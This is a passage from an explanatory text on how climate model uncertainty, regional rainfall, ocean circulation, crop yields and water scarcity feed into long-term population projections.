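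A weakness of this division is that scenario uncertainty is only the spread among the scenarios the researcher includes, which have no agreed probabilities. Central estimates of warming by 2100 ran from 1.5°C to 4.7°C in the old set and run from 1.6°C to 3.3°C in the new one, so changing sets roughly halves scenario uncertainty. That would hardly narrow the total uncertainty for a region's rainfall. Model uncertainty has a similar problem, because many models share code and assumptions, and an error common to all of them doesn't show up as disagreement.

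### Why temperature is easier to predict than rainfall

Greenhouse gases reduce the heat that the Earth loses to space, so the surface warms until the outgoing heat balances the incoming sunlight again. This raises temperatures almost everywhere, which is why models rarely disagree about the direction of a region's long-term temperature trend. The size of the rise varies by place in fairly predictable ways. According to Hausfather, land is warming about 50% faster than the world as a whole and has already warmed by more than 2°C. If that ratio holds, 2.9°C of global warming means more than 4°C on average over land. People often underestimate a country's warming because they apply the global figure to it directly.

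Rainfall depends on how much water vapour the air holds and on where the winds carry it. The first part is basic physics: air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. The second part depends on the position of storm tracks, monsoons and the tropical rain belt, and models disagree about how these will move. For a region that gets most of its rain from moisture blown in from elsewhere, a rough approximation is:

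rainfall = moisture in the air × inflow of air

Suppose the region warms by 3°C and its air holds 22% more moisture. If the inflow weakens by 10%, rainfall rises by about 10%, but if it weakens by 25%, rainfall falls by about 8%. Two models can therefore project the same temperature and moisture but opposite changes in rainfall because of a modest difference in the winds. In 2014 the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd argued that circulation of this kind is the main reason for low confidence in regional projections, because theory provides little guidance on how it should change and the observed trends are small compared with natural fluctuations.

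*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for comparing climate models with observations, notes that CMIP6 models improved on the previous generation for most large-scale measures but still have important errors in regional rainfall patterns. Aerosols, the fine particles that come from burning fuel, also affect local rainfall, but Van Vuuren and colleagues report that models show no robust regional pattern in response to them.

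### What many runs of one model show

Researchers can isolate internal variability by running one model many times with the same emissions and almost identical starting conditions. In 2015 the US National Center for Atmospheric Research introduced a set of 30 such runs, whose starting air temperatures differed by less than a trillionth of a degree. Because weather is chaotic, the runs soon had completely different weather, although greenhouse gases had the same influence in all of them.

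Across the 30 runs, trends in North American winter temperature from 1963 to 2012 ranged from strong warming over most of the continent to cooling over large parts of it. Over those fifty years, about two generations in a population projection, chance alone could offset the warming in one region or double it in another.

In 2020 a team led by Flavio Lehner used such sets, called large ensembles, from seven models to check Hawkins and Sutton's method. The method worked well for the whole world, with a possible bias below 20%, but the bias was up to 50% for regional quantities such as rainfall in the Sahel. A smooth curve fitted to a single run can include a slow natural fluctuation, which the method then counts as a response to emissions.

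For CMIP7, Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage at least five runs of each scenario. In the invented example, where internal variability has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of five runs would typically be off by about 2.2 points, and the average of 50 by about 0.7. More runs give a better estimate of the underlying change, but they don't make the future any less variable, because the real world will follow only one path. That variability matters more for a single country than for the world's population, because a dry half-century in one region may coincide with a wet one in another.

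### Opposite projections for the Sahel

The Sahel, the dry belt along the southern edge of the Sahara, depends on a short summer monsoon. Rainfall there declined sharply from the late 1960s to the 1980s, and severe famines followed. In 2006 Kerry Cook and Edward Vizy examined how several climate models represented the West African monsoon. Of the three they found most realistic for the 20th century, one projected severe drying in the Sahel later in the 21st century, another wet conditions throughout the century, and the third modest drying.

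Warming could make the Sahel wetter or drier. As the Sahara and the northern hemisphere warm, they draw the monsoon further north, which brings more rain. But warmer tropical oceans heat the upper atmosphere, which makes it harder for moist air over Africa to rise and form storms. Which effect is stronger depends on small differences in where the oceans warm most. More recent models tend to project a wetter centre and east and a drier far west, but they still differ widely on the size of the change and the position of the boundary.

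Averaging the models is a poor solution. If half of them project 20% more rain and half project 20% less, the average shows no change, which none of them predicts. A demographer who used that average would find almost no effect on crops or rivers and might report that the Sahel's population was insensitive to climate. Running the population model once with the wet climate and once with the dry one would show how much the difference in rainfall changes the projected population.

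### A weaker Atlantic circulation

Some regional trends could even reverse if the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation slowed or shut down. This circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. Around Greenland and Iceland the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. Warming and extra fresh water from rain and melting ice make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker current then brings less salt north, which makes the water lighter still. Because of this feedback, the circulation might shut down instead of just slowing.

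Suppose a region in north-western Europe would warm by 3.5°C if the ocean circulation stayed the same. If a weaker circulation offsets 1.5°C of that warming, the region still warms by 2°C. If a shutdown cools it by 5°C, the region ends up 1.5°C colder than at the start while the rest of the world is much hotter. In simulations that René van Westen and Michiel Baatsen published in 2025, north-western Europe had far colder winters than before industrialization when the circulation collapsed and the world warmed by about 2°C. Under a high-emissions scenario, greenhouse warming outweighed the cooling.

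The effects reach beyond Europe. When less heat flows north, the tropical rain belt shifts south, which would make the dry outcome more likely in the Sahel. Sea level would also rise further along parts of the North Atlantic coast.

In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that the circulation would weaken this century and had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Research since then has pulled in both directions:

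- In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used past sea surface temperatures to predict a collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Other researchers replied that the records and the assumptions were too uncertain to give a date.
- In 2025 a team led by Jonathan Baker tested 34 climate models with extreme warming or large amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface.
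- Also in 2025, a team led by David Bonan used present-day observations to narrow the models' range and estimated a weakening of 18% to 43% by 2100.
- Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues followed model runs beyond 2100 in the same year. The northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% of those with intermediate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions.

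Baker's and Drijfhout's results conflict less than they seem to, because the Atlantic circulation can shut down in the north while a weak remnant continues elsewhere. The shares of model runs aren't probabilities, since few models have run that far. Most models leave out meltwater from Greenland, which would weaken the circulation further. Direct measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so the record is too short to distinguish a long-term decline from natural swings.

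It seems reasonable for a population projection to 2100 to include a weakening in its main range and a shutdown as a separate case. Treating a shutdown as a remote possibility is harder to justify in a projection to 2300, because most model runs that reach a shutdown do so after 2100.

### Adding local detail

A typical global climate model divides the surface into cells about 100 kilometres wide. One cell may contain a coast, a city and a mountain range, and the model gives them all the same temperature. Downscaling means producing finer detail from a global model's output. In dynamical downscaling, a regional model with smaller cells simulates one part of the world, taking the winds, temperature and moisture at its edges from a global model. In statistical downscaling, researchers use past records to relate large-scale weather to conditions at a particular place.

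*Fifteen years of regional climate downscaling in CORDEX-Australasia*, a 2026 review, finds that regional models clearly improve on global ones for extreme temperatures, heavy rain, coasts and mountainous terrain. Its results also fit the pattern Hawkins and Sutton described. The regional models consistently project substantial warming, and emissions are the main uncertainty. Projected changes in rainfall vary much more from place to place.

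Downscaling can't correct a large-scale error that comes from the global model. If the global model sends too few storms towards Spain, the regional model will simulate too little rain there, valley by valley. The map will look more precise, but the uncertainty about the storms will be unchanged. Downscaling five global models gives a better idea of the range of possible climates than downscaling one of them in finer detail.

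Researchers usually also apply bias correction, which adjusts model output to match local records. If a model's summers have averaged 28°C where thermometers recorded 30°C, they add 2°C to its future summers. The correction matters greatly for estimating heat deaths or crop failure, which may begin at a particular temperature, but it assumes that the model's error will stay the same in a warmer climate. It also works badly where the model puts the monsoon in the wrong place, because adjusting the amount of rain does not correct what caused it in the model.

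Models with cells only a few kilometres wide can simulate individual thunderstorms, which coarser models represent by approximate formulas. In 2014 a team led by Elizabeth Kendon compared two versions of a British model. The version with 1.5-kilometre cells showed heavier summer downpours in a warmer climate, but the version with 12-kilometre cells did not. Kendon and others later found larger increases in extreme rain over Africa with a fine model than with a coarse one. However, halving the width of the cells requires four times as many of them and time steps half as long, so the amount of computation grows about eightfold. At that rate, going from 100-kilometre cells to 3-kilometre cells takes tens of thousands of times as much computation. Research groups can therefore do only a few such runs, which tell them little about internal variability or disagreement among models.

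Machine learning lets researchers do climate calculations with much less computing, but it has limits, which the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) describes in *AI and climate modeling update*. An emulator is a program trained to reproduce the output of a physics-based model or past weather. Emulators already forecast weather very well, and climate researchers use them to fill in extra scenarios and enlarge ensembles. But they learn correlations that may not hold in a different climate. When researchers compared atmospheric emulators trained on past weather by raising ocean temperatures uniformly, the emulators gave very different and mostly unreliable responses. None of the emulators Schmidt discusses yet has its own sensitivity to CO2, so none can replace a physics-based model for projecting the climate of 2100.

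Van Vuuren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for CMIP7. Emulators trained on climate models can supply average temperature and rainfall for scenarios that nobody has run. They are still less reliable for daily data and for keeping variables consistent with each other, such as heat and humidity on the same day. Studies of heat deaths use such data. AI agents may help indirectly. Schmidt reports that they recently translated a full ocean model into code that runs on graphics processors, without compromising its physics. This could make larger ensembles of physics-based models practical to run.

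### How past projections compare with observed trends

Global temperature projections have a good record. In 2020, a team led by Hausfather compared 17 of them, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after the team adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

Regional trends are a harder test for climate models. In 2013 Geert Jan van Oldenborgh and colleagues checked how often observed local trends from 1950 to 2011 fell within the range of a large set of models. Local temperature trends fell within it about as often as they should. The researchers then removed the part due to global warming to test whether the models had the regional pattern right, and too many observations fell outside the range. For rainfall, the range was too narrow however they defined the trend. Most of the period had already passed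 when the modellers built the models, so this was, if anything, an easier test than predicting the future.

Later studies have found places where models and observations differ. In western Europe, extreme heat has risen by about 3.4°C for each degree of global warming, faster than models simulate. In 2023 a team led by Robert Vautard attributed about 0.8°C of that to more frequent southerly winds, and none of the 170 simulations they examined had a wind-driven trend as large. In 2024 Isla Simpson and colleagues reported that the air over many dry regions had not become moister since 1980, although models simulated an increase in moisture. In East Africa, the spring rains declined for decades from the 1980s, while most models projected more rain in the future.

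Mismatches like these have two possible explanations. The models may respond wrongly to greenhouse gases, in which case their projections are wrong too. Or an unusual natural fluctuation may have occurred, in which case the trend may fade or reverse. *ClimateBench v2.0* explains why these are hard to tell apart. A model should reproduce the response to human influence and the typical size of natural fluctuations, but it is not expected to reproduce their timing, and the historical record mixes the response with the fluctuations.

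Someone building a projection can check the models by comparing the region's observed trend with the individual model runs, not just with their average. If the observed trend lies near the edge of the runs or outside them, the future range should be wider than the models' spread. Extending the observed trend instead of using the models is risky, because a trend over a few decades may be mostly due to chance.

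### Choosing climates for a population projection

The most obvious way to include climate uncertainty in a population projection is to run the population model many times, each time with the output of a different climate model, to produce a range of populations. This suits temperature, because climate models differ mainly in how much warming they project. Each run should take all its climate variables from the same simulation. Combining the hottest model's temperatures with the driest model's rainfall may produce a climate that neither model would simulate, and mixing days from different simulations breaks the link between drought and heat.

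A range of model results also reflects the models' errors. Several CMIP6 models warm faster than the historical evidence supports, so a simple average of the models overstates warming. Using warming levels avoids much of this problem. The researcher takes each model's regional climate from the years when that model's world is, say, 3°C warmer than in 1850 to 1900, whenever that happens. A simple model such as FaIR is then used to estimate the date. By Hausfather's figures, the 3°C climate would apply in the 2080s under the high scenario, when a child born in 2026 would be in their late fifties, and around 2110 under the medium one, when they would be about 84. Changing the emissions scenario then requires new dates but no new regional simulations.

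The method assumes that a region's climate depends only on how warm the world is. That is a fair approximation while temperatures are rising, but a weaker one after they peak. *A Comparison of Regional Climate Changes* (2026) uses ten models to compare a world that stops emitting CO2 with one that emits too much and later removes it. Regional climates differed between the two paths even when the expected global warming was the same. The models also agreed poorly on the regional patterns. A user of the low-to-negative scenario should therefore take the regional output for the actual years after the peak, rather than reuse output from before it.

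Storylines are better than a range or a warming level for handling disagreement about whether rainfall will rise or fall in a place like the Sahel, which neither of those resolves. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how one region's climate might develop, given a stated assumption about the large-scale causes. In 2017 Giuseppe Zappa and Theodore Shepherd built storylines for winter in Europe from two such causes, the warming of the upper tropical atmosphere and the strength of the winds high above the Arctic. Mediterranean rainfall decreased most when the tropics warmed strongly and the Arctic winds strengthened. Each storyline includes the reasons the region dries, so later observations of the tropics and the Arctic can help show which one is developing.

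A set of climate scenarios for the Sahel at 3°C of global warming might include a stronger monsoon that reaches further north, a monsoon weakened by warm tropical oceans, and a southward shift of the rain belt after the Atlantic circulation shuts down. For each scenario, the demographer would take daily temperature and rainfall from a climate model run that matches it and make a separate population projection.

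Storylines don't come with probabilities, so it would be wrong to assume that each of three storylines has a one-in-three chance. A national planner can still use them to check whether the water supply would survive a drier climate. But to publish an 80% range, as the UN does, a forecaster has to weight the storylines by judgement and say so, because the weights can't be derived from climate models or past trends.

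## Estimating the effects on food and water

To include climate change in a population projection, a demographer first has to estimate how the projected heat and rainfall would affect food and water. The calculation for food has more steps than the one for water. Bad weather lowers yields (the harvest per hectare). Lower yields reduce the food supply and raise prices, farming families lose income, and some households eat less or worse. Undernourished children are then more likely to die of infections, and the population changes only at this last step.

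The effect weakens at the early steps because people react. In 2014 a team led by Gerald Nelson used nine economic models to estimate how people would respond to lower crop yields. Without any response, climate change would lower yields by an average of 17% by 2050. In the models, higher prices led farmers to farm more intensively, which cut the yield loss to 11%, and to plant 11% more land with the main crops. People consumed 3% less than they would have in an unchanged climate.

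The later steps can make the effect larger again. The poorest households may spend more than half their income on food, so when average consumption falls by 3%, theirs can fall by much more. Hunger and disease also worsen each other, because undernourished children fall ill more easily and children with diarrhoea absorb less of what they eat.

### Two ways to estimate yields

Researchers estimate yields either by simulating plants or by studying past harvests. A process-based crop model simulates a crop day by day, with equations for the sunlight its leaves absorb, the water its roots take up and the grain it forms. In the Global Gridded Crop Model Intercomparison, many such models simulate the world's cropland in cells about 50 kilometres wide.

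The 2021 round of the Global Gridded Crop Model Intercomparison combined twelve crop models with five climate models and kept farming methods constant. Under the old highest emissions scenario, world maize production at the end of the century was projected to be 24% lower than in 1983 to 2013. The previous round, from 2014, had projected a 1% gain. For wheat, the projected gain grew from about 10% to 18%. The 25 percentage point change for maize is a good reason not to rely on either round alone. Differences among the crop models, rather than among the climate models, accounted for 69% of the variance in the maize results.

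A statistical study instead compares harvests in the same place in hotter and cooler years. It uses the differences to estimate an exposure-response function, here a curve relating weather to yield. The curve for maize turns downwards above about 29°C, according to the Salata Institute's *Public Comment on the DOE* (2025), which a group of climate economists sent to the US Department of Energy. Damage can therefore grow much faster than temperature. For example, 3°C of warming would take a 30°C afternoon from one degree above the threshold to four.

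Past harvests reflect what farmers did and include damage that crop models often omit, such as that from pests. But a farmer who has one hot year can't respond as fully as one who expects fifty and can switch varieties or install irrigation.

Hultgren and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that slower response in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*. They collected harvest records for maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. Together, these crops supply two-thirds of the world's crop calories. Their model let the effect of weather on yields vary with a region's usual climate, income and irrigation, because they assumed that farmers in similar circumstances make similar decisions. When a region in the projection becomes hotter or richer, its yields start to respond to weather as those of hotter or richer regions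 do today.

Each 1°C of global warming reduces food production by an estimated 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories a year, or 4.4% of present output. Adaptation and income growth would offset 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century if emissions are high, but only 6% and 12% if emissions are moderate. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* puts the remaining loss at 8% in 2050 whatever happens to emissions, and at 11% by 2100 if emissions fall rapidly to net zero or 24% if they keep rising.

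News reports mostly quoted another version of the result, a loss of 120 kilocalories per person per day for each degree of warming. Dividing the total by that figure gives about 12.6 billion people, so the figure is presumably based on a projected population. For today's 8.2 billion people, the same total would be about 184 kilocalories per person per day. Demographers would do better to divide the total by the population in their own projection.

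The assumption that farmers in similar climates act alike could make the estimated harvest losses too low or too high. Farmers in hot regions have had generations to build canals and select suitable crops, and a region that becomes equally hot by 2080 may lack the time or the water to do the same, so its losses could be underestimated. Losses could also be overestimated, because data on past harvests can't include crops that nobody has bred yet.

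Simulations tend to assume more adaptation than Hultgren and colleagues observed. In *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change*, a collection of published simulations, the median yield loss is 6.2% without adaptation and 1.6% with it, though the comparison is rough because the two medians come from different sets of simulations. Part of the difference may be what *Climate impacts on long-term silage maize yield in Germany* calls an "adaptation illusion". Some of the measures in crop models, such as better varieties, would raise yields in any climate. If a projection already assumes that yields will rise as farming improves, treating those measures as adaptation counts them twice.

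The two methods agree most on maize and least on wheat. The table compares their results for the end of the century under very high emissions.

| Crop | Crop models, 2021 round (world) | Hultgren and colleagues (by region) |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | −24% | About −40% in the US grain belt and eastern China, −15% in South America and central Africa |
| Wheat | +18% | −15% to −25% in Europe, Africa and South America, −30% to −40% in China, Russia and North America |
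| Soybeans | −2% | About −50% in the US, +20% in wet parts of Brazil |
| Rice | +2% | A small gain worldwide, with mixed results in India and South-East Asia |

*Global wheat yields would be '10%' higher without climate change* (Dwyer, 2025) reports a study of 1974 to 2023 by David Lobell and Stefania Di Tommaso. It found that changes in climate have already made yields 8% to 12% lower for wheat, 12% to 14% lower for barley and 4% lower for maize than they would otherwise have been. Yields of the five main crops still rose by 69% to 123% over the same period, so a demographer who sees only that rise could easily conclude that climate had no effect.

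The study also tested climate models. Stanford University's *Rising heat and dry air cut global crop yields* (2025) reports that the air over farmland in Europe and China dried much more than the models had indicated, while the American Midwest warmed and dried less than they had indicated. Such errors carry over into yield projections, whichever method produces them.

### Carbon dioxide fertilisation

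Much of the disagreement about wheat comes from the effect of carbon dioxide. Plants make sugar from CO2, so more of it in the air can raise yields, an effect called carbon dioxide fertilisation. Wheat, rice, soybeans and most other crops are C3 plants, in which the enzyme that captures CO2 also reacts with oxygen and wastes energy. Extra CO2 reduces this waste. C4 plants, such as maize and sorghum, already concentrate CO2 around the enzyme, so they gain little from having more. But in both kinds, the leaf pores narrow when CO2 is plentiful, so the plant loses less water, which helps in a drought.

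Researchers measure the effect of extra CO2 on crops by releasing the gas from pipes around plots in open fields. *30 years of free-air carbon dioxide enrichment (FACE)* (2020) summarizes the results from 14 sites. An extra 200 parts per million (ppm), a little under half of today's concentration, raised the yields of C3 crops by about 18% in good conditions. The gain was only 10% where nitrogen was short or where the crop was about 2°C warmer. Maize and sorghum yields rose only in drought. Most crops also contained less zinc and iron, so a larger harvest may not mean better nutrition.

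Crop models include this gain in their equations. In the wheat model used in *Extreme heat and drought at flowering could threaten global wheat yields*, a doubling of CO2 makes plants grow 30% more for the same sunlight. *CO2 Fertilization in Plants from Physiological Mechanisms to Sustainable Deployment*, a 2026 review, notes that models usually show a smaller gain when a shortage of nitrogen or phosphorus can limit growth. When the 2021 comparison held CO2 constant, the crop models' median result for wheat changed from a gain to a loss of about 15%, which is much closer to the statistical estimates.

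The effect of CO2 on crop yields is hard to estimate from past harvests because its concentration has risen smoothly and at nearly the same pace everywhere, while seeds, machinery and fertiliser use improved over the same decades. The economists Charles Taylor and Wolfram Schlenker tried to overcome this problem by using satellite data to compare American counties where CO2 was slightly above or below its usual level.

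The Salata Institute comment, which Schlenker helped write, shows how much their estimate has changed. In the lowest of four emissions scenarios, heat alone reduces US maize yields by 43% by 2100. In the 2023 draft, extra CO2 raised them by 81%:

0.57 × 1.81 = 1.03, a net gain of 3%

Taylor and Schlenker then found that CO2 varies more among the plants than in the whole column of air that the satellite measures. A given difference in yield therefore went with a larger difference in CO2. After this correction and the addition of newer data, the gain fell to 18%:

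0.57 × 1.18 = 0.67, a net loss of 33%

Even 18% looks high for maize, which showed a gain only in drought in the open-air experiments. The revised figure for soybeans is 20%, close to the experimental result.

The economist Ross McKitrick reaches the most optimistic recent conclusion. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture*, a 2017 analysis led by Frances Moore, combined about 1,000 published estimates and projected falling yields. Half the records in the underlying database lacked at least one variable, usually the change in CO2. In *Extended crop yield meta-analysis data do not support upward SCC revision*, McKitrick (2025) recovered 360 of these records. With them included, projected average yields stayed level or rose for every crop, even at 5°C of warming.

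Recovering the missing records improved the data, but the projected gains aren't statistically distinguishable from zero. McKitrick's equation also gives maize and sorghum about 16% more yield for a doubling of CO2, which the experiments contradict. The 5°C case requires an increase in CO2 of about 610 ppm, while the largest increase in the data is 505 ppm. The world average is also the wrong figure for demographers to use, because McKitrick too finds that warming does more harm in the tropics, where most future population growth will occur.

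### Trade, stocks and new cropland

In a country that can import food, the local harvest affects farmers' incomes more than it affects what everyone else eats. The losses that Hultgren and colleagues project for North America and other breadbaskets would therefore affect poor importing countries mainly by raising food prices.

Trade protects people from food shortages only while exporters keep selling. In 2007 and 2008 harvests were good, but the world price of rice roughly tripled after India, Vietnam and other countries restricted exports. Losses in global maize production could trigger similar restrictions, according to *The impact of 1.5 °C and 2.0 °C global warming*.

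Grain stocks help in a single bad year but don't protect against a permanent fall in yields, because nobody could then refill them. The world stores enough cereals to last three or four months, but China holds around half of these stocks and exports little.

Bad harvests in several exporting countries at once would strain trade and stocks. In 2018 a team led by Michelle Tigchelaar estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than 10% of their production in the same year. The chance was virtually zero in the recent climate, 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. The team assumed no adaptation and measured losses against present-day yields, so the 86% largely reflects lower average yields rather than the chance of bad weather hitting all four countries at once.

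Over decades, farmers can make up for lower yields by planting more land. *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions* (2026) models this response in 235 river basins. But clearing forest releases carbon, and the best land is usually in use already. A country such as Egypt, where nearly all farmland depends on irrigation, can expand its farmland much less than Brazil can.

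### From food supply to undernutrition and deaths

Income growth affects projected hunger far more than climate does. *Ozone pollution reduction partially offsets the negative impact of climate change mitigation* (Xia, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) uses six economic models with yields from the crop model comparison, and includes the effect of heat on livestock and farm workers. In its projections without further warming, the number of people at risk of hunger falls by 386 million between 2020 and 2050, to 334 million, mainly because people in poorer countries earn more. Warming under a high-emissions scenario adds 7.5 million, and most of the models' estimates are between 5 and 39 million.

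Cutting emissions could increase hunger more than warming does by 2050. In the same study, a carbon tax strict enough for the 1.5°C goal raises food prices and puts 61 million more people at risk of hunger. The tax also reduces ozone pollution, which damages crops, and this offsets about 8 million of the increase. A low-emissions scenario in a population projection may therefore not have less hunger, although the benefits of lower emissions grow after 2050 and governments could compensate poor households for the tax.

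*Global impacts of heat and water stress on food production* (2024) gives much higher figures, with 556 million to 1.36 billion more people severely food insecure in 2050 than in 2020. Xia and colleagues instead compare 2050 with and without warming, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In the 2024 model, world food production also falls by 6% to 14% over those thirty years, which would be a sharp break with the past half-century. Society matters as much as climate in this model. Replacing SSP2 with SSP3, the pathway of rival regions, adds 425 million people at the same emissions, while moving from medium to very high emissions within SSP2 adds 379 million.

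The harm in bad years can be much greater than these averages. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) linked more frequent heatwaves and droughts to an extra 151 million people with moderate or severe food insecurity in 2022. It used surveys from 124 countries, which count people who skip meals or settle for poorer food as well as those who are chronically short of calories. The result is a statistical association, so it may include the effects of other problems in hot, dry years.

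Young children are the most important group for population. Researchers often measure their long-term undernutrition by stunting, which means being much too short for their age. *A global-level model of the potential impacts of climate change* (Lloyd, Bangalore and colleagues, 2018) projected stunting in 44 countries from food prices and the incomes of the poorest fifth. Reducing poverty would mean around 30 million fewer stunted children in 2030, according to *Climate change, nutrition and stunting*, an article from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Climate change would add about 0.6 to 1 million. Higher food prices increased stunting in countries where many people were poor and food was expensive relative to income, but tended to reduce it in better-off countries, probably because farming families earned more.

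In 2014 the World Health Organization estimated that climate change would cause about 95,000 extra child deaths a year from undernutrition around 2030. Nearly 5 million children under five now die each year from all causes, so these deaths would add about 2%.

A larger and often-quoted estimate, for adults, comes from *Global and regional health effects of future food production under climate change* (Springmann, Mason-D'Croz and colleagues, 2016), which projected about 529,000 extra deaths in 2050. In this projection, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Impact of climate change on food production* (2016), climate change removes about a third of the expected improvement in food supply, leaving each person with 99 fewer kilocalories a day and 4% less fruit and vegetables than in an unchanged climate. The loss of fruit and vegetables causes about twice as many deaths as undernutrition,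 and almost three-quarters of all the extra deaths occur in China and India.

A diet short of fruit and vegetables mainly raises the risk of heart disease, stroke and cancer, which kill people mostly after they have had their children. The 529,000 deaths are mainly from these diseases rather than famine, so applying them evenly to all ages would greatly overstate the effect on later births.

### Measures of water scarcity

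The most common measure of water scarcity divides a country's renewable water by its population. Renewable water is the amount that rain, snow and rivers from neighbouring countries supply in an average year. Thresholds based on the work of the Swedish hydrologist Malin Falkenmark in the 1980s classify the result in cubic metres per person per year:

- below 1,700, water stress
- below 1,000, water scarcity
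- below 500, absolute scarcity

This scale measures water per person, so a growing country moves down it even if its rivers stay the same. Pakistan has about 247 billion cubic metres of renewable water a year, mostly from the Indus and its tributaries. The table shows that amount divided by past population and by the UN's medium projection, along with the effect of a 20% loss of water.

| Year | Population (millions) | Cubic metres per person, supply unchanged | With 20% less water |
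|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 46 | 5,370 | |
| 2000 | 154 | 1,600 | |
| 2024 | 251 | 980 | |
| 2050 | about 370 | 670 | 530 |
| 2100 | 511 | 480 | 390 |

Population growth took Pakistan below the first threshold in the late 1990s and below the second around 2023. It would take the country below the third by 2100 even without climate change. Estimates of how many people climate change will push into water scarcity often include the effect of population growth. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to use the same population projection with and without climate change.

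Another measure divides the water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers by the renewable supply, and many researchers call a ratio above 40% severe stress. This accounts for how much a country uses, but both measures can miss seasonal shortages. In 2016 Mesfin Mekonnen and Arjen Hoekstra used monthly data and found that about 4 billion people live with severe scarcity for at least one month a year. None of these ratios shows shortages in places that have plenty of river water but no money for pumps and pipes.

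### Rainfall, glaciers and groundwater

A small change in rainfall can cause a proportionally larger change in river flow. Suppose a catchment receives 500 millimetres of rain a year, of which 400 evaporate and 100 reach the river. If rainfall drops by 10% to 450 millimetres and evaporation drops only to 380, the river gets 70 millimetres, a fall of 30%. Model projections often differ even on whether rainfall will rise or fall, and converting rainfall to river flow magnifies the difference.

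Glaciers affect the timing of a river's flow more than its long-term total. A shrinking glacier might gain 10 units of water a year as snow and release 12 as meltwater. As warming speeds up the melting, the river's flow rises to a maximum, which hydrologists call peak water, and then declines as the ice runs out. Once the glacier is gone, the river still flows because the 10 units still fall on the mountain, but they run off in spring or as rain instead of in the hot months when farmers need them most.

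In 2018 Matthias Huss and Regine Hock modelled 56 large river basins with glaciers and found that annual runoff from the glaciers had already peaked in about half of them. Regional evidence is patchy. Central Asia's irrigated farms rely heavily on mountain rivers, but the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *First comprehensive climate impact assessment for Central Asia* appeared only in October 2026.

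Groundwater runs short mainly because farmers pump it faster than rain and rivers replace it, which can happen without any change in climate. Warming adds to the problem when crops need more water or rivers become less reliable. Satellite measurements of gravity showed that north-western India lost about 18 billion cubic metres of groundwater a year between 2002 and 2008. In 2021 a team led by Meha Jain estimated that if farmers in India's depleted areas lost all their groundwater and found no substitute, the area of winter crops would shrink by up to 20% nationwide and by up to 68% in those areas. Yield projections that assume today's irrigation will continue leave out this loss.

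### The Indus basin

In 2010 a team led by Walter Immerzeel projected that the upper Indus basin would supply about 8% less water around the middle of the century. In 2014 Immerzeel and others published a study that treated the mountains better and projected an increase until at least 2050, mainly because the glaciers would release more meltwater. An unchanged annual supply is therefore a reasonable central assumption for a projection to 2050.

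The timing of the water supply matters more than the annual total. In 2019 a team led by Hester Biemans calculated that meltwater supplies up to 60% of the basin's irrigation in the months before the monsoon. When the glaciers' contribution declines later in the century, it will affect farmers first in those months. More dams could store water from one season for use in another. Farmers could also pump more groundwater, but in parts of the basin the water table is already falling or the groundwater is too salty to use.

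The monsoon may strengthen, but this would help only if the rain arrives at a useful time and doesn't cause floods. There is also a political risk, because most of Pakistan's water comes from across its borders, and in April 2025 India suspended the 1960 treaty that divides the rivers between the two countries. A demographer could reasonably test supplies 20% above and below today's, which would give Pakistan between 390 and 580 cubic metres per person in 2100. In either case, population growth accounts for most of the fall from 980.

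### Why water scarcity seldom limits population directly

Even 390 cubic metres is about ten times what a person needs at home, since a generous 100 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing comes to 37 cubic metres a year. Farming takes about 70% of the water that people withdraw worldwide, and more than 90% in Pakistan. A shortage therefore reduces irrigation long before a country as a whole runs out of drinking water, although individual towns can run out.

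A country can also import food instead of growing it. A tonne of wheat takes well over a thousand cubic metres of water to grow, so a dry country saves that water by importing it. Jordan has less than 100 cubic metres of renewable water per person, far below the threshold for absolute scarcity. Yet its population has grown from under 1 million in 1960 to more than 11 million, partly because of refugees. Pakistan could free water to grow food for its own people by growing less sugar cane or exporting less rice.

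The effects of water scarcity depend on income, because a poor country may be unable to import grain or desalinate seawater as a rich one can. Farmers who lose their irrigation also lose their living, even if food is still available in shops. Some will move, but drought's effect on migration needs a separate estimate.

### Inputs for a population projection

The most useful measure of climate change's effect through the food supply is a change in the death rate of young children, estimated separately for a richer and a poorer future. The demographer can start with yield changes for the crops that a country grows and imports, using both crop models and statistical estimates, then use an economic model to convert the yield changes into prices and consumption, and health studies to relate consumption to child deaths. The incomes must come from the same SSP as the births, because combining SSP3's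 high fertility with SSP2's faster income growth would describe a society that is in neither pathway.

The effect on the world's population is probably small in this century unless food or water supplies break down. If 95,000 more children died every year from 2025 to 2100, that would be about 7 million deaths. Allowing for the children they would have had, the world's population in 2100 would be roughly 0.1% lower. In a poor country where many children are already undernourished, the percentage could be many times larger, so its projection needs its own estimate.

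A projection should include water through its effects on irrigation and crop yields, and on diarrhoea where clean water is short. Water scarcity thresholds are useful for describing a result, but a projection shouldn't use them as a ceiling on population.

Several results are too uncertain to give as a single central figure, including whether world wheat production will rise or fall, how much water will be available from rivers fed by uncertain rainfall, and how many people will be hungry in 2100. Late-century export bans and simultaneous harvest failures belong in separate scenarios because there is no good basis for assigning them probabilities.

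Whatever figures the demographer chooses, they should include only the harm beyond what past death rates already reflect.

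## Judging whether a place will remain habitable

A country with enough food and water can still contain places where people can't or won't live. Researchers call such places uninhabitable, but they use the word in at least four senses, and the map of uninhabitable places is different for each.

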